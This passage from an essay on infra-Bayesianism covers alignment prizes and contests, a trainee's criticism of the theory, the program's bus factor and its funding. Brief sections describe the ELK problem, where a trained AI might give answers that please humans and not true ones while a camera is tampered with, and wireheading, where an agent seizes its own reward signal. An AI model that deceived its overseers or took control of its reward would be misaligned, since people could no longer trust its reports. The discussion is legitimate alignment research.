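dollars an hour. For 1,000 hours of work and a 10 per cent chance, this is $5. The bottom of the salary range for ALTER's research job, $60,000 for a year of about 2,000 hours, is $30 an hour, and the employee gets it whether or not the theorem works out. To match that over 1,000 hours, an entrant would need a 60 per cent chance of winning.

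Nobody knows the real hours or chances, so the table below shows results under other assumptions. The first row adds the 835 hours of preparation estimated earlier for Kosoy's reading list.

| Entrant | Hours | Chance of winning | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to learn the background first | 1,835 | 10% | $2.70 |
| Knows the background | 1,000 | 10% | $5 |
| Knows the background and is more confident | 1,000 | 30% | $15 |
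| Has a promising idea already | 500 | 30% | $30 |
| Has nearly finished a theorem | 100 | 30% | $150 |

The possibility of a job raises these figures only slightly. Suppose an entrant has a 10 per cent chance of winning, a winner has an even chance of being hired, and the entrant values the job at $50,000 more than the alternative. The possibility of a job then adds $2,500 to the expected value of entering, or $2.50 an hour over 1,000 hours.

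There turned out to be no competition, and any entry that scored 12 points would have won. Someone who had known this might have rated their chances higher, but would still have had to prove the theorem.

The prize made most sense for people who would have done the work anyway. ALTER accepted papers that were also going to academic journals or conferences, so a doctoral student writing about infra-Bayesian logic could have submitted a thesis chapter with almost no extra effort, but there were hardly any such students.

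A prize is cheap for the organisation that offers it because the entrant takes the risk. ALTER paid Weinstein for work that disappointed it, while the failed contest took only the organisers' time. However, few people can afford to spend half a year on mathematics that may earn them nothing.

### Contests with an easier first step

Kosoy herself was one of two winners in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded work on alignment in general. The first round went so well that Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano tripled the planned prize money from $5,000 to $15,000, as they announced in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*. Entries fell sharply after the second round.

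In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then just Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, ran a much bigger contest, with prizes for ideas on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The table combines LessWrong's figures for the earlier prize with ARC's figures for its own.

| Contest | Entries | Winners | Paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
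| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32, and 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| ALTER prize | 1 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

(LessWrong gives the total for the AI Alignment Prize as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

By the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, the average payment per entry was five times what it had been in the first, but there were only a quarter as many entries. The organisers blamed the contest's lack of prestige and also found that running it took too much of their time. Some early entrants may have had work ready when the contest opened, and others may have seen the winning entries and decided they couldn't compete.

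ARC attracted far more people with a problem that an outsider could start on quickly. In the problem, an AI guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera. Someone might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera, so the owners want to train the AI to answer truthfully when they ask whether the diamond is still there. But they can check its answers only in situations they understand. In those situations, a model that has learned to give the true answer scores the same as one that has learned to give the answer a person would give. Entrants had to propose a training method that favours the truthful model.

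ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* already described a case in which answering truthfully takes vastly more computation than imitating a person. An entrant who suggested penalising long computations, hoping that the truthful answer would take less, could therefore find out in an afternoon that the idea fails and try something else.

Entrants could win money without solving the problem. A proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had published earned $5,000, even if ARC could defeat it with a new one. ARC offered up to $50,000 for the best ideas, as ALTER did, though the largest prize ARC awarded was $20,000. It also encouraged "dumb" questions and promised to tell people who sent a rough outline whether they were on the right track, if it had time. For an entrant who spent 30 hours on a proposal, the average payment of $1,391 would be about $46 an hour.

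Karnofsky (2022), who was on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that hiring was also ARC's main purpose in running the contest. He wrote that ARC worried about good candidates ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. The reader who felt far from good enough for ALTER's prize may have judged more accurately, since that prize required a difficult theorem.

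ARC also had an easier subject. Karnofsky pointed out that ELK had no huge body of earlier research to learn, although he expected most people to spend over half their time understanding the rules. Kosoy's contestants would have needed measure theory even if the rules had been friendlier. The ELK figures are also counts of proposals rather than researchers. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people in the first batch, and ARC paid eight of those people. Someone with one good idea about training may not be able to spend years on the problem.

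### A bounty for a translation

The smallest contest connected with infra-Bayesianism produced something useful. In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of the theory in the language of game theory (*$500 Bounty/Contest*, Wentworth 2023). He suspected that the theory was an ordinary two-player zero-sum game expressed in unnecessarily abstract mathematics. In that game, the agent picks a policy, then an adversary picks the worst environment the agent's beliefs allow.

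This translation explains why the sets in the theory are convex. Suppose the adversary can fill an urn so that the chance of drawing red is either 30 or 70 per cent. If it chooses the first urn three times out of four, the overall chance of red is

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70% = 40%.

The adversary can produce any chance between 30 and 70 per cent by changing how often it chooses each urn, so the agent has to allow for the whole range. Kosoy had said in conversation that the game-theoretic view basically worked.

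Wentworth wanted the same treatment for as many of the theory's main definitions and results as possible. He would also pay for an explanation of where the comparison with a game failed. To avoid paying for something he didn't want, he counted his own three-paragraph sketch as an entry, so an explanation had to add to it to earn any money. He admitted that $500 probably wouldn't cover the effort. Four people added $980, though one of them had since heard from someone who knew the theory well that it might not be very insightful.

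Matolcsi received $1,110, or 75 per cent of the $1,480, for his non-technical explanation. That comes to $30 an hour if he spent 37 hours on it, which seems plausible for a short post by someone who had already reviewed the theory at length. According to *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes*, his explanation did not connect the ideas to the mathematics, so the translation Wentworth had asked for had still not been done.

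The $500 bounty also prompted Lorxus's long explanation, which came out three months too late to win any money. It may have helped lead Lorxus to enter ALTER's $50,000 contest, in which Lorxus may have been the only entrant.

### What contestants could not learn

By the end of 2023, ALTER had collected well over 100 responses from people interested in mathematical alignment. But the form took only a few minutes to fill in, and many respondents may have preferred other programs to the LTA.

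At least two works on eligible topics appeared while the contest was open: Malyasova's on population games and Szucs's on infra-Bayesian logic. Neither seems to have been the one submission the contest received. Malyasova and Szucs may have thought their results fell short of the standard, and Szucs would have been ineligible if ALTER was already supporting him. Both had probably been in Kosoy's stream at MATS, so they didn't need the prize to get started.

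A prize can find a person who already proves hard theorems alone, including one without a degree or a famous supervisor. ALTER's rules would also have tested some of the judgement a successor needs, because contestants had to pick their own question within a broad topic. But contestants couldn't get regular correction. If a scholar was about to run into an obstacle Kosoy already knew, she could warn them on the next weekly call, while a contestant who hadn't sent her a proposal might spend months on it and then learn only that the entry had failed.

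ALTER could have offered smaller prizes for smaller tasks. A reader refuted a conjecture under the 2023 status report, and proving a repaired version might have been a reasonable task for a prize of $1,000 or $2,000. Kosoy would then have seen how the winner worked before offering a job. The contest rules described no prize of that size.

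## Criticism from people who learned the theory

Few people can check infra-Bayesianism, because it takes months of study to tell whether an objection to it is good. In February 2023 David Matolcsi reported Kosoy's view that only three people fully understood the 2020 posts. One reader took two of them to be Kosoy and Appel and wondered who the third was.

Matolcsi spent three and a half months in Kosoy's MATS stream and still felt far from a detailed understanding of the theory. But he had learned enough to write his mostly critical review and its mathematical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

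He wrote the review for someone like himself six months earlier, who was thinking of applying to work with Kosoy. He had applied because he was a pure mathematician and hers was the most mathematical approach to alignment, and he had met others who came to it the same way. He later thought this was a bad way to choose a research topic, and compared himself to a man with a hammer looking for nails. He advised newcomers to pick a problem they cared about and try to solve it in their own way before reading the theory. He expected that most would fail, but that they would then understand why Kosoy had made her choices.

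### What a low-regret agent may still do

The companion discusses whether an agent with low regret behaves sensibly in an environment that none of its hypotheses describes. Matolcsi devised his own cases to test the limits of infra-Bayesian learning.

One of his examples is easier to follow with a hot stove, the weather and made-up penalties. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 for each rainy day and another 0.2 whenever it touches the stove, and it knows it can't affect the weather. It touches the stove every day as long as the weather so far has strictly alternated between sun and rain, starting with sun. After the first exception, it never touches the stove again.

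Suppose also that each of its hypotheses gives every day the same chance of rain. If the true chance is one half, the agent touches the stove on an average of two days in its life, and the average is at most 2.2 for any other constant chance. Its total regret is therefore less than 0.5. But if the weather alternates, the agent burns its hand every day and loses 200 over 1,000 days.

Matolcsi used the square-free numbers, which no square larger than 1 divides (6 and 10 are square-free, but 8 and 9 are not). Rain on exactly the square-free days is a simple pattern, yet hypotheses with finitely many states give it almost no chance of lasting. As with Gelb's coin, adding this one pattern to the hypotheses would still leave out others. Matolcsi admitted that an agent with such a rule seemed contrived, but Kosoy wants provable guarantees, and low regret doesn't exclude the rule.

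Infra-Bayesianism does better here, because its hypotheses can be incomplete. A hypothesis might require only that the sun shines on every day whose number is divisible by 4 or 9. In the worst case it rains on all the other days, which are two thirds of the total, so an agent that leaves the stove alone loses at most about 0.667 a day. Suppose instead that the agent touches the stove as long as rain falls on exactly the square-free days, which are about 60.8 per cent of all days. In that weather it loses 0.608 a day to the rain and 0.2 to the stove. The total, 0.808, is more than 0.667, so the agent's rule has high regret against this hypothesis, and a good learner can't follow it. The hypothesis protects the agent without referring to square-free numbers, even though it fails to predict the sunshine on about 6 per cent of days.

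This is an advance on classical learning theory, as Matolcsi acknowledged. But the protection fails when the world turns out much better than any of the agent's hypotheses guarantees. If the agent's only hypothesis about the weather is that anything may happen, the best it can guarantee is a loss of 1 a day. If the weather in fact alternates, the agent can touch the stove every day, lose 0.7 a day, and still do better than its guarantee. Matolcsi caricatured the result as an agent that believes in an evil deity, finds a coin in its pocket, can't explain its good luck, and celebrates by touching the stove.

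The best remedy he had heard was to add hypotheses that limit how bad unexplained events can be on average. He asked what period the average would cover. If the hypothesis predicts a sunny day in every ten, ever longer spells of rain will refute it, and the original problem returns. If the average covers the agent's whole life, the hypotheses have to refer to its length, which makes some of them impossible to test in time. For example, an agent might suspect that the stove will burn it for the first half of its life and then turn things to gold. It can find out only by burning its hand for half its life, however long it lives.

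He also considered agents that follow the best possible policy for their prior, not just one with low regret. Such an agent would never touch the stove in the example, because touching it leaves the agent worse off in any weather. But suppose the agent thinks its actions might affect the weather, and the weather spells out a message in Morse code promising a long run of sunshine if it keeps touching the stove until a certain day. With a sufficiently strange prior, the agent obeys, the sunshine doesn't come, and it then believes the next promise, for a substantial part of its life. Matolcsi found that infra-Bayesian agents could be fooled in the same way. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this in both theories. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and a colleague had proved in 2011 that a predictor with such a prior learns that every second bit of a sequence is the same, whatever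 the other bits are. If every second bit is only *usually* the same, nobody knew whether it learns the right odds.

### Kosoy's defence of the stove

Kosoy replied that Matolcsi had misread the agent's behaviour. She argued that it touches the stove to explore, as any agent must in order to learn, and that early chemists probably looked just as foolish to their neighbours. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring and had already learned that the stove burns, and that a change in the weather shouldn't cancel the guarantee that it would act on that knowledge.

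She conceded that a regret bound doesn't rule the behaviour out, but she expected a natural algorithm, such as one modelled on UCB, to touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. To exclude the behaviour, she then proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent settle on a policy that is still the best when a little noise is added to the environment. She soon withdrew this, because two infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be true of the same environment while no single policy is best for both. By the end of the exchange she was inclined to accept the behaviour. If an agent's hypotheses are rich enough, touching the stove might always help in some way it hasn't tried, so it can never learn that the stove is simply bad.

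This objection remains, because the regret bounds that Kosoy and Appel have proved since then also compare the agent with a worst-case guarantee. They therefore permit the same behaviour in a favourable environment. There may be no useful theory that forbids this behaviour, as Kosoy came to suspect, but nobody has proved that.

They also disagreed about whether anyone could find hypotheses detailed enough to avoid these failures and still small enough for an agent to use. Matolcsi was sceptical, while Kosoy thought it natural to assume that such hypotheses exist. She wrote that a simplicity prior restricted to programs with limited resources almost works, and that the only obstacle is that some problems are hard to compute, which might not apply to a slightly different prior. She added that deep learning already shows that a simple algorithm can do well in many domains. That is some evidence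 that such a prior exists, though not that anyone will be able to write it down and prove theorems about it.

### Results, traps and Newcomb's problem

Matolcsi complained in his review that infra-Bayesianism had many definitions and conjectures but very few proven properties of its agents that couldn't also be proved for AIXI. He thought the output was impressive for two people in a few years, and reported that Kosoy agreed there was no strong evidence yet that the framework would be especially fruitful. The regret bounds from 2024 and 2025 partly address this complaint. However, they apply to bandits and episodic settings, where an agent can always recover from a mistake, so they don't help with traps, which he considered AIXI's most serious failing.

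He did praise the theory's handling of Newcomb's problem, but another reader thought the praise was too generous. That reader saw the Nirvana trick as a "philosophical shell game" that explained nothing, because the theorist marks the cases to ignore by giving them infinite reward and then ignores them.

Kosoy replied that a more general version of the mathematics no longer needs the trick, and that the reader had missed the point of these puzzles. The usual decision theories assume an agent that already knows how the world works, but she was interested in one that has to learn this by playing many times. A classical learner can fail to reach the best possible reward in some of these repeated games, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if every case that affects the outcome has some chance of happening. If one of those cases has no chance of happening, as when both boxes are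 clear and the predictor never errs, she thought nobody should expect success. An agent has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something that would be impossible if the hypothesis were true, or it can't learn at all. The reader still expected more of a learning agent, and Kosoy answered that there was probably a theorem showing this to be impossible.

She then corrected herself, because her husband, Marcus Ogren, knew infra-Bayesian physicalism well enough to spot a mistake about it in her comment. Physicalist agents would take one box in a repeated version of the puzzle with clear boxes, but they go wrong in more complicated cases. Suppose the agent first presses button A or button B, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An agent that means to press A may regard what it would do after pressing B as not really its own behaviour,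 and therefore unpredictable. It may then take both boxes.

### Whether real AI resembles the ideal

The non-mathematical part of the review is about whether any of this will matter. Matolcsi used chess to explain the case for studying ideal agents. Nobody can predict a grandmaster's moves from his neurons, but one can prove that a perfect player would never fall for a well-known beginner's trap, and hope that a strong player is close enough to perfect to avoid it too.

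Matolcsi then asked whether a theory of ideal agents would have helped anyone deal with Napoleon. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind, but knowing how a Bayesian differs from an infra-Bayesian wouldn't have helped British generals predict his movements. Matolcsi expected the first AI able to defeat humanity to be similar, a collection of rough heuristics far from any ideal. Kosoy hoped either to build AI on principles people understand or to learn in what sense deep learning approximates the ideal. Matolcsi thought that training methods nobody understands would produce powerful AI first. By his account, Kosoy guessed that a better understanding of infra-Bayesianism would still give useful insights into real systems as approximations to it.

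The dispute is about how closely real systems resemble infra-Bayesian agents, so no theorem about those agents can settle it. A proof that some practical algorithm satisfies one of Kosoy's regret bounds would be better evidence, but so far researchers have such algorithms only for small problems.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, described a related disagreement in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* in September 2021, though he said his confidence was low. He found some of Kosoy's views hard to understand, partly because of how she explained them and partly, he argued, because she started from different assumptions. His example was how each of them thought about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Someone who starts from a likely design has to find such faults and fix them one at a time. A design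 that provably meets the kind of guarantee Kosoy starts from does not have these faults, but she may never find one that is also powerful.

A discussion of quantilization under Byrnes's post shows what Kosoy's approach can add. In quantilization, an AI picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a human might take. The AI is then at most ten times as likely as the human to do any particular harmful thing, but over six such choices in a row, the limit for the whole sequence rises to a million times. One commenter feared that repeated quantilization would produce an unaligned intelligence acting through human-like behaviour. Kosoy had pointed out to the commenter that a version of delegative reinforcement learning, her method in which an agent can hand decisions to a human, avoids the problem because the agent relies on the human to judge expected utility. This addresses a flaw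 in one method but doesn't settle whether Byrnes should start from designs or from guarantees.

### An agent that cannot call anything bad

Matolcsi found infra-Bayesian physicalism the most interesting part of the agenda, but also thought it had the worst flaw. As in Szucs's work on quantum mechanics, the agent's values depend on which computations are running, not on one description of physics. This protects it from an ontological crisis, in which an agent that values humans might read a chemistry textbook, conclude that only atoms exist, and find that its values no longer refer to anything. Matolcsi took it as a good sign that a theory built for another purpose had solved this problem, though he was uneasy about reducing everything valuable to computation.

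The flaw is the monotonicity principle, under which the agent can't treat running any computation as bad. One reader of Kosoy's 2021 post *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* had gathered that the principle was important and problematic, and asked her to explain it without symbols.

The table below lists two programs, one that simulates a child enjoying an ice cream and another that simulates a person being tortured. The second column gives values that an ordinary person might accept. In the original theory, however, a hypothesis can specify that a program is running but never that it isn't, because it might be running somewhere out of sight. The agent judges by the worst case, so it has to use the lowest value it can't exclude, shown in the third column.

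| Programs known to be running | Ordinary value | Worst case the agent can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −100 |
| Ice cream only | 1 | −99 |
| Torture only | −100 | −100 |
| Both | −99 | −99 |

The theory therefore forbids preferring a world with neither program to a world with only the torture. If somebody offers the child an ice cream if the agent runs the torture, the agent accepts, because −99 is better than −100. For all the agent knows, the torture is already running, and under physicalism the same experience happening twice is no different from it happening once.

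Matolcsi thought this disqualified the framework. He wrote that he would rather have an AI that killed everybody to make paperclips than one that couldn't conceive of anything worse than non-existence. Kosoy agreed that the problem was serious, but suggested that the universe is probably finite, so an agent that ran a miserable computation would lose the chance to run a happy one in its place. Matolcsi replied that the agent might still put everyone on Earth into labour camps if this got its spacecraft to other galaxies slightly sooner.

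In April 2023 he argued in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* that the problem also arises outside physicalism. He needed only the moral assumption that torturing many identical copies of a person is less bad than the number of copies would suggest. If the badness grows as the square root of that number, the first copy adds 1 and the millionth adds only about 0.0005. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the unseen parts of the universe are already full of tortured copies, and even a very small pleasure then outweighs the torture of one more copy.

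Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything at all to be simulated somewhere, as physicalism's do. She had made that assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient properties when an agent moves to a more detailed model of the world. She conjectured that these properties matter for learning, but didn't know whether they were necessary. She also repeated that she wasn't proposing to build a sovereign AI on the first set of philosophical assumptions that came to mind. Her reply answers the objection for ordinary infra-Bayesianism, since an agent may have hypotheses that exclude the hidden copies, but the objection still applies to physicalism.

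A commenter objected to worst-case reasoning itself. On a test with five options per question, someone who deliberately answers every question wrongly scores 0, while someone who guesses scores about 20 per cent, so a little random interference raises the first person's score. Similarly, sabotage would probably improve a world that someone had carefully arranged to cause suffering. The commenter wanted an imaginary adversary that pushes the world towards disorder rather than the worst possible state, but admitted not knowing how this would affect the theory's proofs.

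### The repair

Matolcsi wrote that he saw no way to remove the monotonicity principle without changing the whole machinery. He hoped somebody would report in a year or two on whether an alternative existed. Kosoy later sketched a solution that kept much of the machinery but changed which hypotheses the agent may hold.

Roughly, the new hypotheses must meet two conditions. If one program's output determines whether another runs, the first must be running too. And if two programs are logically equivalent, either both run or neither does. Kosoy also gave a new way to turn a physical theory into such a hypothesis, under which a program runs only if the theory contains a reason why it must. If nothing in the agent's physics requires the torture to be running, the agent can use the ordinary values in the table. Refusing the offer is then worth 0 and accepting it −99, so the agent refuses.

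Ogren published a full account in April 2025. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains the theory for people who haven't read the 2021 post and gives new definitions without the monotonicity requirement.

The repair addresses what an agent can want more fully than what it can learn. Kosoy noted that even in the new framework, an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not. The agent may now prefer a universe without torture, but theorists will have trouble guaranteeing that it learns whether its own universe contains any.

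It is also unclear how many people have checked the repair. LessWrong lists no comments under Ogren's post. One of Kosoy's trainees raised the objection, and Kosoy and her husband wrote the published answer.

### What the training produced

On the same list, Matolcsi's review has 109 points from readers and its mathematical companion has 9. The companion's only four comments make up the exchange about the stove, so nobody else joined the discussion where the argument depended on the mathematics.

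Even so, the stream taught at least one person to judge the program for himself. Matolcsi chose his own test cases and found behaviour that Kosoy's definition of success permits. His work led her to propose a stronger definition and then to see why it failed. A successor would need to do the same kind of work. But Matolcsi concluded that new researchers should look for other directions, and he planned to do so himself. By his account, Kosoy had answered his questions for three months, and he still doubted that the answers would matter for the AI people were likely to build.

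MATS linked to the review on its page recruiting for Kosoy's stream, so later applicants could read a former trainee's reasons for leaving before applying.

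## How many people do the research, and who pays them

Matolcsi is one of a few dozen people who have written publicly about infra-Bayesianism, and about half of them explained or discussed it without adding to it. LessWrong lists 69 posts under the topic, but seven are mainly about something else. The other 62 posts and the research papers on the LTA have at least 43 authors in total.

| What they published | People | Examples |
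|---|---|---|
| Explanations, discussion or criticism | 20 | Shimi, Gelb, Matolcsi, Byrnes |
| New results in one year only | 20 | Çataltepe, Ogren, Pathak, Aryal and colleagues |
| New results in two or more years | 3 | Kosoy, Appel, Szucs |

The count may miss a few people because the list doesn't show who wrote joint posts. The sorting is also rough, since some of the 20 explainers may have proved something new. Gelb's posts, for instance, contain many proofs, though she presents them as an introduction. Counting her as having proved something new would move her down only one row, because all her posts date from 2025.

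Fifteen of the 20 people in the middle row co-wrote one paper, the SPAR group's implementation. The other five all know Kosoy personally. Çataltepe was her trainee, Malyasova and hannagabor probably were, Pathak is her colleague and Ogren is her husband. So until 2026, nobody on the list seems to have published a new result without knowing her.

### Counting the bus factor

One rough estimate of the program's bus factor is the smallest number of people who together wrote more than half of its main results. The table counts the foundations of the theory and every research paper as main results.

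| Year | Result | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Basic theory of infra-Bayesianism | Appel, Kosoy |
| 2021 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Kosoy |
| 2024 | Imprecise bandits | Kosoy |
| 2024 | String machines | Çataltepe, Kosoy |
| 2025 | Regret bounds for robust decision making | Appel, Kosoy |
| 2025 | Physicalism without the monotonicity principle | Ogren |
| 2025 | Ambiguous online learning | Kosoy |
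| 2026 | Stringological sequence prediction | Kosoy |
| 2026 | Working infra-Bayesian agent | Aryal and colleagues |
| 2026 | Efficient algorithm for robust bandits | Kosoy, Pathak |

(In ambiguous online learning, several answers to a question may be acceptable, and the learner has to give any one of them.)

Kosoy is an author of eight of the ten results, so the research would stall if she left. If the credit for each result is split equally among its authors, her share still adds up to six of the ten. She also sketched the repair to physicalism that Ogren published.

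This rule undercounts Appel, who put much of his work into forum posts, and other rules would give different shares. Ten more posts by Appel, Szucs, Malyasova and hannagabor contain new mathematics. If they count equally, Kosoy has eight of the 20 results, and the top two contributors together have more than half.

| Rule | Bus factor | People |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the ten main results | 1 | Kosoy |
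| More than half of those results and the ten posts | 2 | Kosoy, with either Appel or Szucs |
| More than half of the reading time of single-author posts | 2 | Appel and Kosoy |
| More than half of the single-author posts | 3 | Appel, Gelb and Kosoy |
| Everyone with new results in two or more years | 3 | Appel, Kosoy and Szucs |

By LessWrong's estimates, the 54 single-author posts on the subject take 1,076 minutes to read. Appel's 12 posts account for 414 of those minutes and Kosoy's seven for 158. Reading time understates Kosoy's share because her papers are listed as one-minute announcements.

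The rules that give three are the least convincing. Gelb's explanations make the theory easier to learn, but they don't show that she could direct research on it, and it is unclear whether Szucs still works on the LTA. Appel is a much stronger candidate. He developed much of the theory in his own posts and is the first author of the 2025 paper on regret bounds. Infra-Bayesianism therefore probably has a bus factor of two. The bus factor for the newer work on compact hypotheses and efficient prediction seems closer to one, because Çataltepe's paper is the only result there with an author besides Kosoy.

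### Who has paid for the work

The program has depended on a few grant-makers for most of its history. MIRI supported Kosoy's research and tried to hire someone to explain it in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on reducing future suffering, gave Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 for a three-month project to summarise infra-Bayesianism. LessWrong's list has no summary under his name, though he may have used a pseudonym.

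The FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm, funded ALTER's mathematician through a program that let selected people recommend grants. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, but Weinstein's work seems to have continued into 2023. It is unclear how much of the grant ALTER had received before the bankruptcy or whether it had to return any.

ALTER found other support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which listed it for $339,900 in the second half of 2023 but didn't say how much was for the LTA rather than ALTER's other work. The American project that hired Szucs and Appel also takes donations from the public under the name *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*.

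The British government became a funder through ARIA. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's list of projects in a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, includes Kosoy's project at ALTER as "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". ARIA now marks it as closed, while several others on the list are still active. Few funders employ anyone who could judge the work as directly as the programme's designer, David Dalrymple, who knew this area of mathematics and published a short introduction to imprecise beliefs in July 2026.

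The best figure for the program's total cost is about $400,000 a year, or $200,000 per researcher. It comes from *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. Kosoy was asking for about a year's salary and expenses for a third researcher at CORAL, where the team was then just Kosoy and Appel. The $400,000 they had spent in the past year came from ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one winner decides where the pool goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid Kosoy personally.

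The appeal raised nothing, and nobody commented on it. Pathak had joined CORAL by October 2026, so it seems to have found money elsewhere. In their paper, Kosoy and Pathak thank ARIA and Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker not on the earlier list of funders.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), another government body, has taken up some of Kosoy's questions, though neither her Manifund appeal nor the October 2026 paper mentions it as a funder. *Learning Theory*, AISI's list of research questions for its Alignment Project, includes the problem of finding a way to describe hypotheses that makes it efficient both to find the best plan and to calculate how much reward the agent loses by having to learn. It gives string machines as one possible answer and cites Kosoy's 2023 report. Researchers who see the list might apply to AISI for money to work on her problem, and they wouldn't need a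 place in one of her programmes.

### Links with universities

Kosoy is now a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, and she describes her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER as "one and the same". Moran and three colleagues had already studied a related idea, hypotheses that may output "don't know" for some examples and so describe only part of the world.

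Papers from the program have also begun to appear in academic venues. Kosoy's work on imprecise bandits appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and the Conference on Learning Theory accepted the paper with Appel in 2025 and the one on ambiguous learning in 2026. Referees for these venues can check a proof without having an opinion about alignment, so they take over some of the judging from Kosoy, who still decides which theorems the program needs.

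In late 2025 she gave seven talks at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*. Her topics included efficient sequence prediction, bandits, Newcomb's problem and the case for mathematical rigour in alignment. Other participants included Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI is the LTA's starting point, and researchers who study neural networks using geometry. Pathak, then at the University of Waterloo, also lectured there.

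Academics may have their own reasons to care about these problems. Game theorists, for example, have studied one of them, the grain of truth problem, for decades. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. Each looks for a strategy that does well against everything in the class, but that strategy may lie outside the class. If Alice's does, Bob's assumption about her is false. Kosoy and Pathak use this example to argue for learners that don't need realizability.

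Cole Wyeth, also of Waterloo, works on the same problem with a different tool, reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Wyeth also lectured in Sydney, and he knows enough about imprecise probability to have rediscovered part of it, as he recounts in a post on LessWrong's list. So someone can know the mathematics and share the LTA's questions but still work on a different answer.

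### Why there are so few

Kosoy's explanation is a shortage of researchers, not of problems. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, called the LTA "our last best chance" of solving the technical alignment problem. She told mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists that contributing was probably the most important thing they could do, and she listed nine example topics for two to four places. The list supports her claim that there are enough problems, at least ones she has already framed, but it doesn't explain why so few people take them up.

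The mathematics keeps most people out, but thousands have the prerequisites, which are ordinary for a doctoral student in the right part of mathematics. If difficulty were the only obstacle, more of these people should have joined once introductions were available. The organisers of the Sydney meeting thought that many mathematicians wanted to work on AI safety but lacked a clear entry point. Pathak's case fits this, because he already knew learning theory and had a joint paper with Kosoy 20 months after asking her for a list of problems. The SPAR trainees also got through the basic theory in a few months, though for an implementation rather than a proof.

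A shortage of money has clearly stopped particular plans, including the 2025 mentorship programme, but it explains less about the years before that. ALTER had a salary for a mathematician in 2022, which led to one disappointing hire, and then a $50,000 prize, which attracted one unsuccessful entry. Small grants were fairly easy to get. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2023* that the fund had paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over 16 months. It accepted 37 per cent of all applications, and half of those it considered in full.

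The average grant was about $37,000, enough for someone to try the research for a few months. A researcher at CORAL costs $200,000 a year, more than five such grants. So money probably matters most after people have shown they can do the work. Szucs, the only MATS scholar who visibly stayed with the program, had a salary.

Doubt about the program's value is harder to measure, because people who doubt it mostly do something else. Matolcsi is the clearest case of such doubt. He had a scholarship and Kosoy's attention, and neither easier mathematics nor more money would have answered his objections. But ARIA, AISI and Coefficient Giving have all found the work or its questions worth some support, so doubt is far from universal among people in a position to judge.

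Doubt and lack of money are also hard to separate, since donors who doubt the program don't give. The Manifund appeal may have failed because donors had read about the LTA and weren't convinced, or because hardly anyone saw the page.

The most useful evidence would come from people who know the mathematics and have been offered pay, because a lack of either can't explain their decisions. Only a few such cases are public, and they support different explanations. Matolcsi left because of doubt. Szucs stayed for at least two years. Weinstein produced no known paper, perhaps because he had too little guidance, which is a fourth explanation. Malyasova, hannagabor and Çataltepe have not said publicly why they published nothing more. The main obstacle at that stage was money if most of them would have continued with a salary, and doubt if they preferred other research.

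The results of the test Kosoy planned for applicants to the 2025 programme would also help show how well lack of money explains that year. It would be a very good explanation if ten people had passed and she could pay none of them, but a poor one if only one had passed. She has published no results, and may never have sent the test after the funding fell through.

Few people are candidates, probably because the work is difficult, and most of them stay away, probably because they have doubts about it or prefer other work. The program also has money for only two or three full-time researchers. More money would help soonest by funding people Kosoy already knows, but finding new ones would also take a better argument that the theory will be useful.

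### The case for staying small

More people would not necessarily make the program faster. Suppose each trainee takes four hours of Kosoy's 40-hour week, for calls, drafts and questions. Five trainees then take half her time, and the program loses output unless each of them produces at least a tenth of what she would have produced alone. A beginner may not manage that. But someone who needs only an hour a week in the second year has to produce just a fortieth, so training is worthwhile mainly when people stay. Only three people have published new results in more than one year, so the LTA has often spent time on training without getting most of the benefit.

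Weak results also create work, because somebody has to check them and, if they rest on a definition that Kosoy later abandons, redo them. In the Manifund appeal, she listed three ways the hire could fail: finding nobody suitable, choosing someone who turned out not to be skilled enough, and picking an unsuccessful research direction. At CORAL's rate of spending, hiring the wrong person would cost about $200,000 a year and take up her time.

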